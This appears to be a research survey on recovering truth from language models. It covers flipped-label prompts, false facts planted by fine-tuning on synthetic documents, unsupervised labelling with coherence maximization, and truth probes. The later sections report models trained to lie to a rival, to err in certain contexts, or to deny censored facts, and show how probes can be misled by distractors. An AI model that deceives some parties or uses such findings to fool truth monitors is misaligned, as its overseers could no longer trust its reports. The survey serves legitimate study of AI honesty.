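The model reversed its answers most completely on the questions it normally answered best. *f* already adjusts for differences in ordinary accuracy, so this isn't just because accuracy had more room to drop on those questions. But there were only three sets of questions, and training may have given the model fixed answers about itself that an instruction can't easily reverse.

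*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) put untruthful answers directly into the context. When ten earlier question-and-answer pairs were mostly untruthful, GPT-4's truthfulness became much less consistent, though its average changed little. With many untruthful examples, GPT-4 followed the pattern while the other models stayed much the same. The researchers suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to learn from the examples. If so, the other models resisted because they were weak at in-context learning, and their resistance isn't evidence that they held the truth more firmly.

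### Do firmly held answers resist longest?

If resistance measures belief, a model should need more flipped examples to change its answer on claims it is more confident about. A researcher could test this by recording the model's confidence in each claim without demonstrations, sorting the claims by confidence, and then adding flipped examples.

The idea that demonstrations teach a labelling convention leads to a different prediction. Let *q* be the model's confidence in the correct answer to one question, and *r* the probability it gives to the flipped rule. It will give the true label if it judges the claim correctly and applies the usual rule, or if it judges the claim wrongly and applies the flipped one:

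$$P(\text{true label}) = (1-r)\,q + r\,(1-q)$$

| Probability of the flipped rule, *r* | Confident claim, *q* = 0.95 | Uncertain claim, *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 42% |

Confident claims start with the most true labels and end with the fewest. Confident and uncertain claims both cross 50% at the same point, when the flipped rule becomes more probable than the usual one. On this account, the crossover point contains no information about individual claims. The claims differ in how far their share of true labels falls as *r* goes from 0 to 1. This drop is 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percentage points for the confident claim and 20 for the uncertain one.

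If the model instead still gave true labels to claims it was confident about late in a long prompt, but flipped the labels of claims it was unsure about, that would be much better evidence that resistance reflects belief in particular claims.

### False facts planted by training

Researchers can't choose what a model believes about ordinary facts, so they can't check whether a test measures those beliefs correctly. Planting a false fact gives them partial control. Slocum and colleagues did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the falsehood as true. They normally used 40,000 documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

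They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They measured the depth of each belief by its use in related tasks, its robustness to challenge, and its similarity to genuine knowledge inside the model. The tests of robustness included:

- telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense;
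- asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact;
- having another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns.

Most of the planted facts survived these challenges, while false facts given only in a system prompt often didn't. The most absurd claims were fragile even after training. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference for six facts planted in Qwen3-32B.

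Here, resistance to challenge works reasonably well as one measure of belief because it separated trained facts from prompted ones and Slocum and colleagues could compare it with other measures. Unlike a debate, flipped labels give a model no reasons to doubt a claim. They prompt it to use words differently, so it could follow the labels and still defend the same claim in a debate.

A model that is only pretending to believe something could also resist challenges, especially if it was prompted to stay in character. Any test of belief therefore needs a comparison with a model that has been told to pretend.

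Training can also produce failures that look like the effects of a belief. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared models trained on false statements with controls trained on true ones. Llama failed on the decision questions after either kind of training, apparently because it had overfitted to background text in the training data. The falsely trained version gave unusable answers to 648 of the 768 questions, and the truthfully trained version repeated one passage in reply to all of them, although it answered all 12 of the main factual questions correctly.

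### An experiment to validate the flipped-label test

Planted facts could be used to check flipped labels in the way that Slocum and colleagues checked other measures. The following design would keep the alternative explanations under control:

1. Write about 200 pairs of opposite claims about invented events, such as whether a particular merger went ahead. Neither version should be more plausible than the other.
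2. Train one copy of a model on documents supporting the first version of each claim, and another copy on documents supporting the second. Vary the number of documents per claim so that some beliefs are deeper than others.
3. Measure the depth of each belief with tasks that depend on it, challenges and internal probes, and record the model's confidence when it simply has to label the claim "true" or "false".
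4. Build prompts from settled facts with "true" and "false" swapped, in a neutral format with no instruction. End each with a planted claim, and record the log-odds of the two labels after 0, 1, 2, 4 and more demonstrations, up to several hundred.
5. Repeat the test with correct labels and with unrelated ones.
6. Run the whole test on an untrained copy, on a copy trained on the same amount of true text, and on a copy whose prompt tells it to pretend that the claims are true.

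The same claim would then be true for one copy and false for the other, while the wording, label words and demonstrations stayed identical. A consistent difference between the two copies' answers could come only from what they had learned about the claim. Using 200 claims instead of 24 would also reduce the standard error of a weak correlation between flipped-label scores and belief depth from about 0.22 to about 0.07.

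If resistance measures belief, it should take more flipped demonstrations to reverse the model's labels for deeply planted claims than for shallow ones. If the demonstrations only teach a convention, the labels for all the claims should reverse after the same number of demonstrations, and those for the most deeply planted claims should end up the most completely reversed.

Even if resistance correlated with the depth of a belief, that would not be enough to make the test useful. In the formula above, the total swing depends only on *q*, which the researcher already knows from asking the model without demonstrations. Flipped labels would have to predict depth better than that question does, and also distinguish the trained copies from the one that was pretending.

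## Can a model's preference for true labels over flipped ones be used to label data?

A base model should predict a set of true labels more easily than the same set with every label flipped, because the true labels agree with its semantic prior. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses this preference to label data without human help. On several standard tasks, ICM's labels worked about as well as correct ones. But later studies found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. ICM would also probably fail where most people believe something false.

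### How the search works

ICM starts with a set of claims and no labels. A claim might be that a particular solution to a maths problem is correct, and its label is "True" or "False". The algorithm looks for the set of labelled claims, *D*, with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

*P*(*D*) is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model predicts each label when shown all the others:

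$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a claim and *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label. For each term, the algorithm puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt as demonstrations and records the log probability the model gives to *y*<sub>i</sub>. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as "True" labels for two different answers to the same problem. Without this count, the algorithm could get a high score by giving every claim the same label. The weight α is normally 50.

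A thousand claims have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible labellings, far too many to try, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, label them at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled claims.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
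5. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, accept it with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape poor labellings. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the algorithm would accept a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only 2% at the thousandth. The researchers then use the finished labels as demonstrations in a prompt, or fine-tune the base model on them.

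### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for maths and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy on new items for models that learned from different sets of labels.

| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this maths solution correct?) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
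| TruthfulQA (is this answer true?) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

In the Alpaca row, the first column is for labels from individual human annotators, and ICM did better than those. On the blog posts, five people the researchers hired were right only about 60% of the time, so the model had an ability that human labels would not have brought out.

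Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model rated highly. They trained a second assistant the same way with high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

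The assistant is impressive, but it doesn't test the search described above. Its training data was too long to fit in a prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that starts from the model's own predictions and uses fine-tuning instead of demonstrations. People still chose the task, by asking which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

ICM's labels seem to be useful partly because even their errors are consistent with each other. When Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, models learned less from them. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* when predicting how people in various countries and political groups answer survey questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on a survey of national opinions, compared with 71.2% for correct labels. Labels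 that were equally accurate but less consistent with each other gave accuracy about eight points lower, no better than using no examples.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) report similar success with moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels performed as well as or better than models fine-tuned on human labels.

### Why the true set should beat the flipped one

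Alpaca items come in pairs. If "A is more helpful than B" is true, then "B is more helpful than A" is false. Flipping both labels keeps the pair consistent, so flipping every label in the dataset leaves *I*(*D*) unchanged. Only mutual predictability can distinguish the true labels from the flipped ones.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims about which of two behaviors is more harmless. A model could label both "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" as true, or label both as false and their opposites as true. Both labelings are consistent, but the first gets a higher score because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

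In some tasks, the contradiction count also helps distinguish true labels from flipped ones. If a maths problem has one correct solution and three wrong ones with different answers, flipping the labels marks three incompatible answers as "True". The flipped set then scores lower because those labels contradict each other, regardless of how the model interprets them.

ICM cannot find a labeling rule that the model does not already favor. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the poem labeled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

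They also tried starting the search with only wrong labels, which is close to a short flipped-label prompt. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with the 8B model fell only moderately, apparently because the search corrected the early errors. But a flaw in the consistency rule may have helped it do so. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, explain that the rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question must share a label. For example, four cities might all be wrong answers to a question about the largest city in Europe that isn't a capital. The rule requires ICM to call all four true or all four false. Calling all four true is absurd, so the rule pushes the search towards the right labels.

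### Could a large flipped set score almost as well?

There appear to be no published scores for fully flipped sets, so we can only infer how large the preference for true labels is. Results on flipped-label prompts suggest the preference could shrink as the set grows, because the model predicts each label after seeing many other flipped labels and may have learned the flipped rule by then.

The imaginary model that reached its crossover point at 16 flipped demonstrations shows how this might happen. It started with odds of 55 to 1 against the flipped rule. Suppose it also assigns 90% probability to the right answer for each claim, and that true labels strengthen the usual rule as much as flipped ones weaken it.

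| Other labels in the prompt | Probability of each label, true set | Probability of each label, flipped set | Advantage of the true set in *P*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 90% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 64 | 90% | 89% | 1.0 |
| 256 | 90% | 90% | 0.001 |

The advantage of true labels over flipped ones grows at first because there are more labels to add up, then almost disappears. Larger models tend to learn flipped rules from fewer examples, so they would lose the advantage sooner.

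The true set's tiny advantage in score would be a problem only if the search reached the flipped set. If ICM picks eight starting labels by coin toss, six or more will be wrong about 14% of the time. A model that learns quickly from demonstrations might then label the next claims by the flipped rule, and each new label would add to the evidence for that rule. Mahbub and colleagues run the search from several random starts and keep the labels with the highest score. This is sensible, but it guards against flipped sets only if the true set scores noticeably higher at the end.

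The advantage might not disappear completely, because the models Kossen and colleagues tested remained less certain after flipped labels than after ordinary ones, even in long prompts. That gap varied with task and model size, so the risk may too. A researcher could measure the advantage directly and fairly easily, without running the search, by computing *P*(*D*) for the true and flipped labels of a benchmark with known answers and repeating this for different models and set sizes.

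People could also easily detect a complete flip if they knew a few of the answers. If a set of labels is 90% accurate, most of a random sample of five will be correct 99% of the time. If every label in the set is flipped, most of the sample will be wrong equally often.

Tests of internal probes sometimes skip this check. In the discussion under the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one researcher applied ICM's idea to probes and scored each probe in whichever direction gave the better result. A probe that had every answer backwards would have received a perfect score. This scoring is a reasonable test of whether a probe separates true statements from false ones, but it can't show which group is the true one.

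### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. They used the same datasets and measured how much of the benefit of correct labels each simpler method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

*A*<sub>none</sub> is accuracy with no examples or training, and *A*<sub>correct</sub> is accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 51% with no examples, 61% with four randomly labelled examples and 68% with 16 correctly labelled ones, so four random labels recovered nearly 60% of the gap between *A*<sub>none</sub> and *A*<sub>correct</sub>.

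The simplest method puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. A stronger method is repeated self-labelling, or "bootstrapping". The model labels some items without examples, and the researchers then use these labels as demonstrations when it labels more. They repeat this with longer prompts and correct any contradictions after each round.

| Method | Share recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
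|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Self-labelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row extends the 2022 finding that random labels do little harm. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Much of the apparent success of mutual predictability therefore required only showing the model the task's format.

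Neither method calculates mutual predictability, although self-labelling may increase it indirectly, because the model chooses each new label taking earlier ones into account. Self-labelling also doesn't need a step for choosing between the true set of labels and the flipped one, because it starts from the model's ordinary answers, which already favour the true set if most of them are right.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original results with ICM's published code, even though Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 items. If the algorithm had switched to the flipped rule, accuracy would have fallen to about 25%, so the labels seem to have become mostly noise. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping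 at the peak would have required correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

Wen and colleagues checked their results by repeating the experiments with the correct labels removed from the data files, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and another model. Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original study, later got good results too, but these varied by model. On three of four datasets, OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's examples than with none. This suggests that the search can work but isn't yet dependable.

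The method also takes a lot of compute, because each change requires the model to predict every label again. The compute needed therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items this way with a 70B model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end chips, while self-labelling 1,000 items took about 40 minutes.

When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training items instead of the original 2,000 or so, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They suggest that a large amount of correct data teaches the model new things, which its own labels cannot do. They did not test ICM at this size. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026), which studies reinforcement learning on rewards that come from the model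 itself, also reports limits to scaling.

### A theory of why coherence helps

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability when the model predicts them one after another:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 p(y_n \mid x_n, \text{ answers } 1 \text{ to } n-1)$$

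Without the minus sign, χ is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the answers when the model is used to compress them. Answers that follow from a few principles compress better than unrelated ones. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of regularization, which means penalizing complicated explanations so that a learner doesn't read too much into a few examples.

Suppose someone knows the correct answers to *N* randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those *N* by at most

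$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If the model predicts the answers to 1,000 questions in sequence and gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole set takes about 152 bits to encode. With 500 known answers and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies can differ by at most 56 percentage points. With 100 known answers, the limit is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

The theory depends on several assumptions:

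- **Some answers are known.** The guarantee needs correct labels, while ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model already contains this kind of supervision, but their claim that maximizing coherence alone has the same effect is a conjecture.
- **Order doesn't matter.** The joint probability must be the same whichever answer comes first. Real models are sensitive to order, so this holds only approximately.
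- **The model is a good guide to the truth.** The best guarantee comes from the model whose predictions are closest to the process that produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues think a pre-trained model is the best available choice.
- **The worst case is what matters.** Their main theorem concerns very unlikely bad outcomes. It shows that such a model gives the best lower limit on accuracy, but other kinds of regularization might do better in practice, and they haven't compared them.

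Coherence also differs from ICM's score by including the model's predictions for the first few answers, made before it has seen much evidence for a flipped rule. For an ideal Bayesian learner with starting odds of 55 to 1 against that rule, the true set would keep an advantage of about 4 in natural log units, however many answers there were. ICM predicts every label from all the others, so this early preference can fade, as it did in the table above. If this reasoning is right, coherence would be a safer score than mutual predictability, though the true set's advantage per label would still shrink as the set grew.

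In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answer 100 maths problems, each time with some of its other answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. It peaked at 45.9% on average before falling back, so maximizing coherence for too long can reduce accuracy. The process was also unstable unless the researchers kept drawing half of the answers from the original prompt.

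### Three harder kinds of data

The datasets in these experiments are unusually convenient because they contain similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested self-labelling and several kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth inside a model without labels. They left out ICM because self-labelling gives similar accuracy with much less compute.

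The methods can pick up features that stand out more than truth. The researchers took pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

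Training data may be unbalanced. Someone looking for malicious computer commands, for example, may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how well each method ranked malicious command sequences against safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. On the maths problems, some probes did as well as usual when every training example was wrong, but much worse when every one was correct.

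Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but none was much more confident about them than about the political answers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the work, adds that self-labelling marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

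They tried two remedies. One adds some easy examples with known labels, in the hope of steering the method towards truth rather than other features. The other combines many different probes, in case some of them track the truth. Each helped in some cases, but no method did well on all three challenges. Combinations of probes, for example, avoided the political mistake but failed on a similar test with online comments. A probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the malicious commands with a 70B model, but 0.67 with an 8B one.

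### Why a widely held falsehood would defeat the method

Labels score high on mutual predictability when they all follow from a single idea, such as "what most people believe." A model trained on human writing has seen many examples of what most people believe, so where nearly everyone is wrong, the popular answers may be easier for it to predict than the true ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are popular falsehoods. Labels that follow popular belief match the true labels on the other 900. Suppose also that the model predicts both sets equally well on those 900, but on the remaining 100 it gives each popular label a probability of 95% and each true label 80%. The popular set then scores higher by 100 × ln(0.95/0.80), or about 17 log units. ICM would choose the popular set even if the model had all the information needed to work out the truth. Checking for contradictions wouldn't help, because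 the popular answers can be just as consistent with one another as the true ones.

ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is weak evidence against this. The benchmark covers common misconceptions, but many writers have corrected them, so a model can learn both the misconception and the correction from its training data. The flaw in the consistency rule probably raised the score too. The surveys and moral judgments are no better as tests, because the right answer there is whatever people think.

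The experiment with the professor comes closer. The model could often judge the maths problem correctly, but a prominent opinion about the answer pulled its labels away from the truth. Qiu and colleagues answer a similar worry by arguing that a pre-trained model's knowledge already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable. This argument is reasonable for a conspiracy theory that conflicts with most of what the model has read, but not for a falsehood repeated in most of its training data.

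This error would be much harder to notice than a complete flip, because the labels would be right on 900 of the 1,000 claims, and on the other 100 they would match what the people checking them already believed.

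## Can these methods recover the truth from a model that knows it but says otherwise?

Researchers have recovered much of the truth from models that know it but say otherwise, mostly without flipped labels. Most of the successful methods read the model's internal states, fine-tune it or change the form of the prompt. How well they work depends on why the model says something false. The prompt may contain misleading text, training may have taught the model to err in certain contexts, or its developers may have trained it to deny or withhold particular facts.

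### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for models whose answers may be false. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true to look for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, so it needs no correct labels.

1. Write out both answers to each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
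2. Record the model's hidden state for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true.

The training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

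$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Here *p*<sup>+</sup> is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*<sup>−</sup> the probability for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, since otherwise the probe could give every statement a probability of 0.5.

CCS can sort statements into two groups, but it can't tell which group is true. For example, a probe that gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.1 has a CCS loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that swaps the two probabilities. Mutual predictability can choose between a set of labels and its exact opposite because the label words have ordinary meanings, which the CCS loss doesn't use.

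Burns and colleagues suggest a way around this, which is to take one statement from each group and apply the probe to the claim that both are true. Because one of the statements is false, the combined claim is false too, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. This works only if the model handles such combined claims properly. In their own tests, they instead used correct labels to choose the direction that scored better.

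CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

### Models misled by their prompts

The series of wrongly answered questions lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 9.5 points but did not hurt the CCS probe, whose accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, because Burns and colleagues found that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect. The model may have been reacting to unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't clearly show that it knew better than it said. This also wasn't a flipped-label prompt, because the added answers taught no rule that the model could apply to a film review. They included the claims that telescopes work by beams from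 the eye and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

The probe's robustness also depended on which part of the model it read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. Probes on the encoder's states largely kept their accuracy, but accuracy with the decoder's states fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers. This is consistent with the early-layer readings of Halawi and colleagues, in which wrong demonstrations reduced accuracy mostly in the later layers.

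In later tests with stronger prompts, putting "What is the incorrect answer?" before the question cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 85% to 27%, while the CCS probe's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. When the two disagreed under this prompt, the probe was right 86% of the time, compared with 51% under ordinary prompts. By the argument from accurate reversal, a score of 27% on two-way questions already shows that the model could tell the answers apart. The probe helps a reader who doesn't know about the instruction and so wouldn't know to swap the answers.

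Other models did worse. When DeBERTa's prompt mentioned the wrong answer before the question, accuracy fell below 31% for the model itself, for CCS and even for a probe trained on correct labels. The probes scored so far below chance that they were probably detecting which answer the prompt had just mentioned.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes closer to flipped labels, because it put false demonstrations in the prompt. Probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B classified the final answer to a multiple-choice exam question as true or false. They did almost equally well whether or not all the demonstrations were correct. This is encouraging, but it may not have been a hard test, because imperfect demonstrations often do little harm to a model's own answers either.

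The closest match to this case is the opposite-day prompt of Lampinen and colleagues, which reversed the readings of a probe trained on ordinary prompts. Their more robust probe also reversed in the role-play conversations. Reading an earlier layer would not have prevented this, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, where the truth first became reliably readable.

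### Is the probe finding knowledge?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that nothing in the CCS loss favours knowledge over other features. A probe can reach zero loss using any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the prompt contains the word "banana". It gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when "banana" appears, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, which is the lowest possible even for a probe that tracks the truth perfectly.

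The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but training may not find it, because a linear probe can learn only what is easy to read from the hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In each experiment, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points.

- **Random words.** They ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly.
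- **A stated opinion.** The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted the opinion instead of the review's real sentiment.
- **An implied opinion.** In the demonstrations, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, out of dislike for capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the wrong topic for new texts about companies, while staying accurate on other texts.

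The last experiment used a partly flipped prompt, in which the demonstrations were wrong for only one class. It shows that wrong demonstrations can change what CCS finds, but two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate on the same prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that some probes detect the beliefs of a simulated speaker. They acknowledge that when Alice states her opinion, the probe may instead detect whether the answer repeats her word. That explanation doesn't fit the company texts, where Alice had not yet given an opinion. If their suspicion is right, adding more logical rules to CCS won't solve the problem, because any coherent speaker's beliefs obey those rules too.

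Farquhar and colleagues discuss one reply, which they attribute to Burns, that a model should contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could find them all and work out which is the model's own knowledge. They doubt there are so few, because predicting internet text rewards a model for keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

The word "banana" can mislead the probe even when it appears in both versions of the question being compared, because its presence changes how the "Yes" and "No" versions differ. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by grouping similar prompts and subtracting the averages within each group, which removes differences that depend only on the group. This should help with random words, but it is less clear how it would separate truth from a speaker's beliefs when every prompt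 features the same speaker. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still found no unsupervised method that worked reliably despite such distractions.

The logical rule that CCS is named for may also add little to its accuracy. In the original experiments, using only the direction along which the paired hidden states differed most gave 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than CCS.

### Models trained to err in certain contexts

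A misled model might be confused, so *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) studies models that have clearly learned both the truth and a false answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob.

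| Question | When a "Bob" model should say yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | When the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere |
| Is this sum correct? | When its first digit is one too high |
| Is this review positive? | When it contains a word from a list of positive words |

Mallen and colleagues avoided simply reversing the correct labels because they wanted plausible mistakes. They did not test flipped demonstrations on these models.

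They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The truth and the model's answer are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to read either, but the two can differ on Bob's. The researchers scored each probe on how well it ranked true answers above false ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. They then calculated how much of the gap between two reference scores the probe recovered, much as Shrivastava and colleagues did for labelling methods. The lower score came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the upper score came from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

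The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. It was trained on correct labels and, like CCS, used both answers to each question. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe still recovered 75% of the gap, with a score of 0.79 against lower and upper reference scores of 0.53 and 0.87. The harder test matters because people can usually supply correct labels only for easy questions.

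Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth in Bob's prompts, but those in later layers sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose advantage over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing any answers to Bob's questions.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's, which is how people would want to use a method that needs no labels. It was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% with one prompt template and nothing with a mixture of templates. Its main advantage was that it rarely switched to following Bob's answers.

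The researchers also tried to detect when a model should not be trusted. Using only Alice's easy questions as a reference, they looked for unusual patterns in the probes' readings across layers. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. These detectors needed no examples of untruthful behaviour, but they don't provide the right answer.

Models that learn to reverse the truth completely raise a further problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu gave Gemma-2-9B a secret value of 0 or 1, and rewarded it for telling an ally the value and a rival the opposite. After training, the model lied to the rival every time. The model learned this flip from rewards instead of demonstrations.

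A probe trained on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with the rival, which means it ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. When its training also included conversations with the rival, labelled with the true value, it scored 1.000, so the truth had not been lost. Like a probe trained only on Alice's prompts, the first probe could not have learned to distinguish the true answer from the expected one. As in the quirky models, probes transferred better at earlier layers, where those trained only on the ally's conversations could score 1.000.

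The successful probe may have been reading a copy of the secret value, since the prompt stated it. Jayabahu built a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, but three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that lied only to rivals. The better probe also needed correctly labeled examples of lies, which may not be available for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

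### Models trained to deny facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics, rather than models that researchers trained to say false things for an experiment. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 usually gives false information but occasionally answers correctly, which suggests that it has learned the facts.

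The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate questions on 12 censored topics and chose 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately. They also collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini, which had supplied the facts, scored 94.0. The table gives the censored models' average scores.

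| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Plain text completion | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |

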